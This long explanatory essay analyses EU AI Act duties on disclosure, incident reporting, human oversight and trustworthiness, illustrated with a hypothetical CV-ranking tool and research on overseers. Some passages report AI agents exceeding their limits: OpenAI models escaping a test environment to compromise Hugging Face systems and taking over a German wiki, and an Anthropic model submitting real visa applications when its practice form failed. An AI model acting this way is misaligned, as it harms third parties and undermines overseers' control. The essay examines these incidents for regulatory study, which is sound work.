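Two companies can publish different accuracy figures for the same tool because they made different choices in testing it. Suppose a tool that screens job applications cannot read 50 out of 1,000 and is right about 855 of the other 950. A company that leaves out the unreadable applications would report 90% accuracy, while one that counts them as mistakes would report 85.5%. Engineers may prefer the higher figure because it describes the scoring alone, but an applicant whose CV the tool could not read would probably count that as a mistake.

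When the company stopped testing also matters. Suppose the tool's true accuracy is 88% and the company hopes to advertise 90%. If it tests 1,000 applications and then stops, it has about a 3% chance of measuring 90% or more. If it checks the result after the first 100, it has about a one in three chance of measuring 90% or more and stopping there, and it can keep testing if the result is lower.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that providers should have to disclose such judgements and label them as judgements. One of her examples is OpenAI's capability testing of its GPT-6 Astra model. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, treating the model as able but unwilling. OpenAI chose to risk overstating the model's abilities rather than risk missing one. Martino Lena finds this choice defensible and accepts that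 OpenAI partly disclosed it, but she objects that nothing in the company's report distinguishes it from a purely technical decision.

She proposes that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, keep a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where providers have to make such choices. Providers would explain what they decided at each point, but the Office would not tell them what to decide. The Office could then see which companies consistently decided differently from the others and ask them why.

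Annex IV already requires the technical documentation for high-risk systems to include the key design choices and the reasons for them. Martino Lena's proposal would add a common list of questions, so that an authority could easily notice a missing answer. But a provider could still give a vague reason, and she does not want regulators to prescribe what a good reason looks like. The list would also omit any design choice that nobody had recognised as one.

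### What the provider does not know

The Act does least to make providers reveal what they don't know. Article 13 requires warnings about circumstances that are known or foreseeable. If the software company has never tested its tool on applicants under 18, it may not know of any problem with the tool's results for that group and have nothing to declare. A competitor that ran the test and found a problem has to disclose it in the instructions, so its product may look worse even though the company was more careful. The duties on risk management and data reduce this problem by requiring providers to look for risks, but Article 13 does not clearly require them to list what they did not check.

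IFOW's *Inside the Black Box* (2025) is a blog post by Professor Moore, who represents European trade unions on the committee drafting the AI standards. Moore expects that companies will have to rethink how they publicly and legally declare that a system has unpredictable properties. Unpredictability can be a selling point, but the provider of a high-risk system has to state its intended purpose and consider foreseeable misuse. That is awkward when the provider also admits that the system may behave unexpectedly.

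Some gaps in the company's knowledge would be easy to disclose. It could state that it tested the tool on only 12 people with a particular disability, that it tested nobody under 18, and that its last full test was before the March update. A recruiter could act on any of these facts. The company can't list harms that nobody has thought of, but it can describe how it searched for harms. It could say, for example, that it spent two weeks searching and interviewed no rejected applicants.

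A duty to disclose gaps could backfire if companies treated it as a way to avoid blame. A company's lawyers might list forty conditions in which its tool "may not perform as expected", and later blame a supermarket chain that used it for ignoring one of them. This would be harder if the company had to give numbers, such as how many people from each group it had tested the tool on.

### When a provider must report an incident

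If nobody listed a harm before sale, someone has to notice it afterwards and tell people who can act on it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts discovering new risks as one of the main uses of incident reports. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting as an early warning system that should help authorities see harmful patterns.

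The process starts with monitoring. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the software company to collect data on the tool's performance "actively and systematically" throughout its life and, where relevant, to analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. But the article refers only to data that deployers "may" provide, so the company could struggle to do this if the supermarket chain shares little. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for monitoring plans, three months before the high-risk duties start for ranking tools.

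A provider must report a "serious incident", which Article 3(49) defines as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report an incident as soon as it has established that the system caused it, or reasonably likely did, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement across several member states. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the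 authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when this duty started, sixteen months before the duty to build logs into ranking tools. It is unclear how much this early start means in practice, because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems and most of the rules for those systems come later.

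For the ranking tool, the relevant harm is the infringement of rights. The Commission's draft guidance gives the example of a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. But the draft would require reports only for infringements that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale". The Commission reasons that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that needed no action.

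Discrimination by the tool may be visible only on a large scale. Suppose 200 employers use it, and each receives five qualified applicants from the same ethnic group. Because of a flaw in the tool, each employer shortlists two of them instead of three. No single employer is likely to notice, yet 200 people have missed a shortlist. The software company could find the pattern if it collected and compared the results. If it doesn't, it may never become aware of an incident, and the 15-day reporting period won't start. Failing to look may breach the company's monitoring duty, but an authority would have to discover that too.

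The draft guidance also excludes incidents that result from "wrong, unexpected use" by a system's users. This seems fair to the provider, which should not have to answer for everything its customers do. But it removes some of the most informative reports, because the provider could not have included an unexpected use in its list of risks.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal security evaluation and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed this publicly and informed the AI Office. The relevant duty, in Article 55, covers the most capable general-purpose models and also concerns "serious incidents".

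Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. One possible gap in the Act is Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before it goes on the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. A developer that loses control of an unreleased model during an internal test could argue that the Act does not apply.

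Another gap is that the definition requires harm. If staff had stopped the models before they reached Hugging Face, the failure of the test environment would have been the same, but none of the listed harms would have followed. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, calls an event that could have caused harm an AI "hazard", and others call it a near miss. The table applies the definition, with the Commission's draft guidance for the ranking tool, to different events:

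| Event | Must the provider report it? |
|---|---|
| The ranking tool excludes applicants of one ethnicity at many employers | Yes |
| The tool unfairly rejects one applicant because of her ethnicity | Probably not, because the scale is too small |
| Recruiters use the tool in a way nobody expected and shut out a whole group | Probably not, because the use was unexpected |
| A released model breaks into another company's systems and does serious damage | Yes, if the damage counts as one of the listed harms |
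| A model escapes its test environment, but staff stop it in time | No, because no listed harm followed |

California also has a reporting law, but its officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. The threshold is probably too high if one of the main reporting laws does not apply when an AI system breaks into another company.

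Companies sometimes report more than they have to. In September 2026, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious-incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds it hard to fit this event into the definition of a serious incident, since nobody died and no infrastructure failed. He suggests it helped that the code of practice OpenAI has signed says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But a company that reports voluntarily can stop. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, observe that companies currently decide how, when and what to report.

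### Whether anyone learns from the reports

One report can lead other companies to check their own systems. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the Hugging Face incident, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. This is good evidence that reporting works, but it also means some of these companies had not noticed what their own models were doing, or had kept quiet about it.

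In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on the department's website and used that instead. The department processed none of the applications (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Probably no one had listed accidental visa applications as a foreseeable risk. The incident did little damage and would probably fall outside the EU's definition of a serious incident, but a report of it is useful to any developer whose test environment is connected to the internet.

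GovAI points out that EU law doesn't require independent investigations of incidents or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. GovAI recommends both, along with mandatory reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. Near-miss reports would need some filter. For example, if recruiters correct an AI system's wrong ranking of an applicant every day, an authority would learn more from a monthly count of these near misses than from hundreds of separate reports.

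There is little evidence yet on the quality of disclosures for high-risk systems, because most of the duties have not taken effect. The evidence from general-purpose models is mixed at best. GovAI found that the public learned of recent incidents through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. These are basic questions, so the Commission evidently wanted more than the companies had already told it. The newsletter also reports an open letter in which several civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and ask the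 EU to build the capacity to verify them.

To work out how often a system fails, an authority needs to know how much people use it, even if incident reports are perfect. The IIHS, for example, needed Waymo's mileage as well as its crashes.

### Tracing an error afterwards

Defenders of these duties can reply that disclosure can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make a system predictable. Suppose the ranking tool gives some applicants other people's scores after a faulty update. Nobody foresaw this, but the logs record which version scored which application and when. The company can use them to find everyone affected, correct the scores and tell the supermarket chain whom to reconsider. This reply is strong for errors that leave a clear record. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* shows that the Act requires logs for purposes like this, including identifying situations in which a system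 may present a risk.

The reply is weaker when the error is in how people used the scores. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs, which record details such as inputs, outputs, model versions and errors, miss many failures in work that people and AI do together. The ranking tool's log may show that an applicant scored 41 out of 100, but not whether the recruiter opened her application or thought checking low scores was somebody else's job. The paper argues for what logs should contain and does not measure how often they fall short, but its argument fits the ranking tool well.

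Records also help a rejected applicant seek redress. Once she knows that the chain used a high-risk system, she can ask what role it played in the decision. A court or equality body may be able to obtain the documentation and logs, including the other applicants' scores, which she would probably need to prove discrimination. She has to act fairly quickly because the chain only has to keep the logs for six months.

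## Human oversight

Logs help people correct an error after it has done harm. Article 14 of the AI Act is supposed to stop some errors earlier, by having a person watch the system while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the official text, the software company must enable the recruiter who oversees its ranking tool to do five things:

- understand what the tool can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance
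- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the tool, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the tool safely, for instance with a stop button

The company can build oversight measures into the tool, such as a flag on scores based on little data. It can also specify measures for the supermarket chain to carry out, such as having a second recruiter read every tenth rejected application.

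Article 14 aims these measures at risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, "in particular where such risks persist" after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The company can warn the recruiter about known residual risks, such as a tendency to underrate foreign diplomas. But she is also supposed to detect "unexpected performance", which means noticing problems that the company's engineers missed in design and testing. They had months and thousands of applications to find such problems, while she may have a few minutes for each applicant.

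The wording on automation bias is also weaker than it looks, because a recruiter can be fully aware that she tends to trust the scores and still trust them.

### What an overseer needs

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that companies install automatic control because it does a job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. She concluded that the operator has "an impossible task". The European Data Protection Supervisor's report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) quotes this passage and lists many later cases that support her conclusion.

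Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that an overseer can reliably reduce risk only if she can change the outcome, knows enough about the situation, has control over her own actions, and wants to reduce the risk. For someone at work, this largely means having knowledge, time, authority and a reason to intervene.

In 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, after alerting its driver too late for her to react. According to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the collision. An attentive driver might have seen Herzberg without the alert, but the driver was watching a television show on her phone. The car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes, and people are bad at staying attentive when they rarely have to intervene.

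Polish job centres are an example of human oversight without real authority. Between 2014 and 2019, they used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help each person got. Advisers could formally override it, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines, and that some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were formally responsible for reviewing automated debt notices to people on benefits. Management set targets for the number of notices, so staff had more reason to approve the notices than to check them.

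Article 14 does not cover how much time an overseer should have for each decision, or what her employer rewards her for. The deployer's duties cover the overseer's competence and authority, but a company could meet them and still judge its recruiters on how quickly they fill vacancies.

### A recruiter reviewing rankings

Even a recruiter with time, authority and good intentions can make the results worse if she can't tell the tool's mistakes from its correct decisions.

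For example, the tool might sort 1,000 applicants into "shortlist" and "reject" and be right about 950 of them. The recruiter catches 40 of its 50 mistakes, but she also overrides 10% of its correct decisions, which adds 95 mistakes. After her review there are 105 mistakes instead of 50. To improve on the tool, she would have to override fewer than about 4% of its correct decisions. If the tool were right 99% of the time and she still caught 80% of its mistakes, that limit would be about 0.8%.

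This counts all mistakes equally, which may be wrong. If rejecting a qualified person is much worse than interviewing an unqualified one, the chain could let the recruiter add people to the shortlist but not remove them. Her mistakes would then cause some unnecessary interviews.

The most relevant experiment comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work. They also received a loan, invested it at a profit, and decided how much to repay.

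The researchers used the results to train models that predicted how well an applicant would do. The "fair" models had no information about gender or nationality. The "generic" ones did, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Then 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals each made twelve choices between two applicants. Of these professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had recommendations from a fair model and 477 had recommendations from a generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. They paid all the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

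Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared, but the bias by nationality did not shrink. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians. Professionals followed the fair model no more often than the generic one.

The professionals often went against the models' advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software, rather than automation bias. But the generic model still shifted the results against women. Even if someone ignores a biased model most of the time, her decisions can become more biased, because the advice she does follow all favours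 the same group.

The experiment was a hard test of the knowledge condition, because the professionals saw only the information about applicants that the models could use. A real recruiter can read a cover letter or phone the applicant. Researchers at HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, consider human judgement indispensable for ambiguous loan applications. The stakes were low, at around €5 per participant, and the payment rewarded picking a good performer rather than being fair. That incentive may be realistic, because in follow-up interviews the 13 participating professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

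The experiment is good evidence that a warning and the power to override the tool don't prevent discrimination. It is weaker evidence about recruiters who have information about applicants that the tool lacks.

Even a well-informed recruiter will struggle to notice bias against a group, because it does not show in a single applicant's score.

### A clinician reading scans

A radiologist is in a much better position than a recruiter to oversee an AI system. She can read the scan without the AI's help, knows the patient's history, and has the authority and a professional duty to disagree. She may also find out from a biopsy whether she was right, whereas a recruiter almost never learns how a rejected applicant would have done.

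Yet radiologists can be misled too. EDPS describes an experiment, published in *Radiology* in 2023, in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

This is automation bias, the opposite of what Gaudeul and colleagues found. The results may differ because professionals trust software more on a difficult visual task than on judging people, where they think they have an advantage. The two experiments differ in too many ways to confirm this. But if some overseers trust a system too much and others too little, telling them all to be more sceptical will make the second group worse at oversight.

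Explanations do not reliably solve the problem. EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. When an incorrect recommendation came with a simple, easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose significantly worse treatments. A clear explanation can make a bad recommendation more convincing, which is a problem for a law that relies on overseers using "interpretation tools".

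A hospital could instead have the radiologist record her own reading before she sees the AI's. That way, the AI could not influence her first judgement, and any disagreement would show which scans need another look. This takes longer, though, and the hospital may have bought the AI to save time.

The radiologist's knowledge may also decline. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that people who rely on AI get less practice and can lose the expertise they need to oversee it. They cite a 2025 study that found signs of this risk among doctors who perform colonoscopies. The study was observational, so it cannot rule out other causes, but the concern is reasonable. A hospital that checks its radiologists' unaided accuracy only when it introduces the AI would not notice a later decline.

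### A person supervising a software agent

Suppose the supermarket chain replaces its ranking tool with an AI agent, a system that receives a goal and works out the steps itself. The chain asks it to fill 20 vacancies. The agent reads applications, looks up information about applicants, writes to them, books interviews and sends rejections, taking 5,000 actions a day.

Checking each action for ten seconds would take the supervisor almost 14 hours. If she checks 200 at random and five of the day's actions are harmful, she has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one of them. The applicant may already have received the rejection by the time she sees it.

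Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that agents also deprive supervisors of the knowledge they need. Regulation assumes that the people responsible can foresee and control risks. But the user only sets an agent's goal, and the agent chooses how to pursue it and may bring in other AI systems. The developer knows the model's limitations but not how the chain of systems will use it, and those systems may not have information about the limitations. The supervisor can ask the agent why it rejected someone, but the answer may be unrelated to what happened inside the model.

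Reed and colleagues conclude that reviewing an agent's actions afterwards becomes ineffective for managing risk. They add that it is hard to tell from a single failure whether the agent, or a similar one, will fail the same way again.

The argument about explanations and divided knowledge is strong. The claim about single failures goes too far, because developers found similar incidents at other firms after the one at Hugging Face. Managers also oversee employees without foreseeing everything they will do, and can set spending limits or require a second signature. Reed and colleagues reply that agents are less predictable than employees because agents do not reason as people do. A manager's experience with people is therefore a poor guide to which limits an agent needs.

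But some limits require little foresight. The chain could let the agent draft rejections but not send them, and could block every website the agent doesn't need. A block on outside websites would have stopped Anthropic's model from submitting real visa applications instead of practice ones, even if nobody had anticipated that mistake.

Reed and colleagues argue that policies for reviewing an agent's decisions cannot be enough, and that users must also use technical means to restrict what it can do. Gaube and colleagues accept that monitoring multi-agent systems in real time may be infeasible, and that such systems may need guardrails before anyone uses them.

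Restricting an agent also reduces the work it can do. If it cannot send rejections, someone has to approve 300 of them every afternoon and, like the recruiter, has too little time to do it.

Companies also have a reason not to monitor their AI systems too closely. Reed and colleagues point out that thorough monitoring creates evidence of what a company knew, while minimal monitoring lets it claim it didn't know. A supermarket chain that monitors a high-risk system poorly breaches the AI Act, but it will find reasons to suspend the system less often.

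### Making oversight more effective

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it reduces the probability and severity of harm. They divide oversight into at least three layers. For the ranking tool, a recruiter could correct individual scores in real time. An analyst at the software company could compare shortlisting rates across employers each month and have the tool retrained. A compliance officer could check that both act within the law.

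This division deals with one of the recruiter's main problems, because the analyst can see a difference between groups that the recruiter can't see in a single application. But it doesn't help an applicant whom the tool wrongly rejected before the analyst found the pattern.

The framework's questions for each layer are whether overseers have the right information, notice the relevant signs, interpret them correctly, can act, and have a workable action available. Gaube and colleagues applied a template based on these questions to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two overseers shared responsibility so loosely that each might leave a problem to the other. These exercises show that the template can expose weaknesses in a plan, but they did not measure whether it prevents harm.

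Another approach is to call on people only when they are likely to help. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which a system gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The system decides if the set has one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. On some tasks, this makes the combined decisions more accurate. But the 95% holds only if new cases resemble the ones the developer used to set up the method, so it may not hold if the kind of people who apply changes.

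The European standards bodies are working on the details. They originally planned to cover human oversight in a draft standard, prEN 18229-1. Guidance from Spain's AI agency, AESIA (2025), still described it as covering oversight, logging and transparency. By May 2026 the draft covered only logging, according to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, which gives 28 May as the start of the comment stage and 30 May 2027 as the publication date.

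Human oversight is now in a separate draft, prEN 18229-3. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 7 October 2026 as the end of the comment period in Germany. The table of contents that DIN published suggests that the drafters have taken the practical problems seriously, since it has headings on reaction time, overload, testing for automation bias, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. It also treats retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring as separate kinds of measure.

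The draft also covers the independence of reviewers in remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist. Article 14 generally forbids a deployer to act on such a match unless two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Suppose each reviewer confirms 20% of false matches. If they err independently, both will confirm only 4%, but if they make the same mistakes because they trust the system for the same reason, both will confirm 20%, the same share as one reviewer alone.

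### Testing the overseer

Regulators could check oversight against a list of requirements, such as an override button in the tool and training for the recruiter. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that such checklists may not show whether oversight reduces risk. It is also hard to know when a list is complete, because someone can always add another requirement about the overseer's skills or working hours.

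Alternatively, the chain could test the recruiter as an overseer by secretly putting 50 wrong rejections among her normal work and counting how many she corrects. If she corrects 40, her true correction rate is probably between about 67% and 89%. The chain should also count how many correct decisions she overrides, since the harm from those overrides can outweigh the benefit of the mistakes she catches.

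During the negotiations on the Act, Walter (2023) proposed that the law should rely on human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. The policy brief cited a 2022 online experiment in which participants failed to identify and improve incorrect recommendations. Walter's rule would be sensible for failures the company already knows about. But to test a recruiter, the chain can plant only mistakes that someone has thought of. A recruiter who finds 80% of those might find far fewer of the problems that design and testing missed, which are the ones that the human oversight in Article 14 is most needed to catch.

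Even so, overseers sometimes find unexpected errors. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators identified mistakes by automated systems. A recruiter who learns from an applicant about ten years of relevant work that the tool ignored may discover a fault that no test covered.

### Oversight as a way to assign responsibility

The best-known critique of human oversight is from Ben Green, who reviewed 41 policy documents from around the world in 2022. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, quote Green's conclusion that "people are unable to perform the desired oversight functions". Green therefore thought oversight rules gave legitimacy to faulty government algorithms without fixing them. He wanted institutions to provide evidence that people could oversee a system before relying on them to do so.

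Later experiments partly support Green. They show that human oversight often fails, but not that people are incapable of it in every setting. His point about legitimacy is harder to answer. A company that knows its tool has a flaw could sell it with an instruction to review every decision, then blame the recruiter when she misses something. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

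Human oversight can reduce uncertainty about a system, or it can determine who has to answer for the uncertainty that remains. Suppose a recruiter reads 300 randomly chosen applications that a hiring tool rejected and finds no qualified applicant among them. If her judgement is reliable, qualified applicants probably make up less than about 1% of those the tool rejects. A recruiter who approves every list unread produces no evidence about the tool, but the records still show that a person made the decision.

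Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three of their conditions are also the conditions for moral responsibility. If the recruiter has 30 seconds for each application and no way to see a bias, she is not morally responsible for it, even if the chain's procedures name her as the overseer. It would be fairer to hold responsible the organisations that chose the tool and set her workload.

The law can hold an organisation responsible for an AI system's output without requiring a human overseer. Reed and colleagues describe a Dutch tax authority scoring system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants, many from minorities, as suspected of fraud. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data-protection authority rejected this defence because an organisation that uses a system's output is responsible for it.

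Naming an overseer can still be useful. A rejected applicant knows whom to contact, and someone inside the company has a reason to ask for more time or better information. But EU data-protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing, so an employer may want a person at the end of the process even if she changes nothing. The EDPS recommends that employers whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations treat the system as if it made the decisions itself.

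## Trustworthiness and alignment

Accuracy, logs and human oversight each concern one part of an AI system or its use. Regulators and companies also describe whole systems as "trustworthy" or "aligned". A trustworthy system deserves people's trust, and an aligned one behaves as its developers or users intend, or in line with a stated set of values. Anyone who calls a system trustworthy or aligned seems to be promising more than a list of test results.

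### Trust, trustworthiness and reliability

A recruiter who shortlists whoever a ranking tool recommends is trusting the tool. Trust is an attitude, which Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) define in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party despite risk and uncertainty about that party's intentions.

The software company can measure reliability. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A reliability of 90% on last year's applications therefore describes performance under last year's conditions.

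Trustworthiness means deserving trust, and two equally reliable tools can differ in it. Suppose two companies sell tools that each rank 90% of applicants correctly, and both release a faulty update. One company tells every customer the same day, while the other waits for someone to complain. The supermarket chain has better reason to trust the first company, although a test of the two tools would show no difference.

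Some philosophers think that people can rely on AI but cannot genuinely trust it, because it has no intentions. On this view, the recruiter can trust the software company but can only rely on its tool. Laux and colleagues leave the question open and count trust in technology as a kind of trust, because policymakers treat it as one.

Trust can also fall while trustworthiness rises. The UK once required annual reports to Parliament on the use of animals in laboratories, hoping openness would reassure the public. According to Laux and colleagues, the reports seem only to have increased mistrust of scientists and drug companies. People from groups that have faced discrimination may have good reason to distrust a tool that everyone else accepts.

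### From the 2019 guidelines to the AI Act

The expert group that wrote the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. The Commission's 2020 white paper added an economic motive, calling lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI". The AI Act combines the two ideas in Article 1, which lists promoting the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among the Act's aims. The Act tries to make AI deserve trust but, as *Beyond Trustworthy AI* points out, sets no explicit goal for whether people trust it.

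NIST published its own list of characteristics in January 2023 as part of a voluntary framework. It overlaps with the guidelines' seven requirements, and the AI Act has turned most of these into duties for high-risk systems:

| 2019 EU guidelines | Closest NIST characteristic | Closest duty in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | None of its own | Human oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient | Risk management; accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
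| Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced | Data requirements |
| Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | Instructions for deployers |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Checking data for bias |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None of its own | None; mostly voluntary codes |
| Accountability | Accountable and transparent | Documentation, logs and quality management |

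A list like this does not determine how good a system is overall. NIST treats validity and reliability as necessary for all the rest, and considers trustworthiness "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". Judging a system by its weakest characteristics keeps a decent average from hiding a serious flaw. For example, a ranking tool with excellent accuracy and terrible security might get a decent average score, but it would be unsafe to give it applicants' health data.

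The rule is harder to apply when no characteristic is very poor. NIST warns that protecting privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, so the company may have to choose between a slightly less accurate tool and a slightly less private one. Accuracy and privacy have no common scale that would show which is weaker. NIST accepts that analysis can reveal such a trade-off without showing how to resolve it, because the answer depends on the values at stake.

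### What NIST concedes about measurement

NIST defines risk much as the AI Act does, but its *Framing Risk* (2023), another chapter of the framework, acknowledges that risk can be hard to measure. There is no consensus on robust ways to measure risk and trustworthiness. Companies can game a metric or oversimplify what it is supposed to measure. Laboratory results may not match real use, and some systems are too opaque to assess properly. AI systems are also hard to compare with human performance because they do the same work differently.

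NIST sensibly concludes that a risk nobody can measure may be high or low. System B's failure rate is poorly known, so its provider should not treat a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety.

NIST accepts that a risk management framework may not yet be "readily applicable" where people cannot settle how much risk to tolerate. It also advises organisations to safely stop developing and deploying a system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage those risks. Both concessions go further than anything in Article 9 of the AI Act, but they are easier for NIST to make because its framework is voluntary and each organisation sets its own risk tolerance.

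NIST is revising the 2023 version of its *AI Risk Management Framework*, according to the framework's web page. In April 2026, it released a concept note for a companion document on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The companion document is to recommend specific practices to operators.

### Using the framework inside an organisation

A company can work through every characteristic on NIST's list and still leave its system as dangerous as before. Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, examined how this might happen at a lender. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 play a senior executive, a line executive, a middle manager and the person in charge of the system. In each role, it had to apply NIST's framework to a conventional model that scored loan applicants and to a language-model assistant for the staff who assess them.

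Each role faced three problems with each system, such as staff gradually relying on it too much. Five runs of every combination produced 120 responses, which a language model scored. All 120 got full marks for understanding the role and turning the framework into suitable tasks. But only 57 described work that would improve the organisation's control of the system, and only 22 gave a plausible way to reduce the risk.

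The senior executive's responses passed the test of better control 30 times out of 30, and the system owner's only 3 times, partly because the scoring required a link to someone with the authority to act. Of the 60 responses about the scoring model, 17 offered a plausible reduction in risk, compared with 5 of the 60 about the assistant. None of the 20 responses about staff drifting into overreliance on the assistant offered one.

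Simons and Broniatowski explain that the scoring model has obvious points of control, such as thresholds and error rates, whereas the assistant's risks depend on how staff read and use its suggestions. This explanation is plausible and fits the experiments on human oversight, but simulating managers with a language model gives weak evidence about real ones. They suspect that their simulated staff had more information about who could make which decisions than real employees do, so real organisations may do worse.

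### Acceptable risk in place of trustworthiness

Laux and colleagues argue that the EU has confused trustworthiness with something narrower. They wrote about the Commission's 2021 proposal and about AI in public services, where people often cannot refuse to deal with the system. Their argument has six steps:

1. The Act is supposed to produce trustworthy AI, so that more people will use it.
2. A high-risk system counts as trustworthy once it has passed a conformity assessment.
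3. To pass, the provider must judge the system's residual risks acceptable.
4. The Act therefore treats "trustworthy" as meaning "acceptably risky".
5. Whether a risk is acceptable is a value judgement, and the Act mostly leaves it to developers, who have an interest in selling.
6. Trustworthiness is a matter of degree, and an organisation has to maintain it through continuing controls, communication and accountability.

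They conclude that it is futile to label a complex AI system trustworthy before it goes on the market.

The second step remains in the final Act, where Recital 123 still presents conformity assessment as the way to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness". The last step is a weaker criticism, because the Act also requires monitoring, logs and incident reports after sale. The legislators also added rights that were missing from the proposal. Article 85 lets people complain to an authority, and Article 86 lets anyone seriously affected by a high-risk system's output ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision. A rejected applicant can use these rights to challenge a result, but they give her no say in how much risk the software company may accept.

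*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* reads the Act more charitably. It argues that the legislators use risk to assign "proxies of trustworthiness", which people can rely on when they cannot examine a system themselves, and that officials supervise the certification.

A defender of the Act could add that a law can regulate only what someone can measure. A driving examiner counts a learner's mistakes. Nobody can measure whether other drivers should trust the learner, but the test still keeps some dangerous people off the road. On this view, the Act can likewise require providers to report error rates and keep logs, and leave the rest of trustworthiness to reputation and experience.

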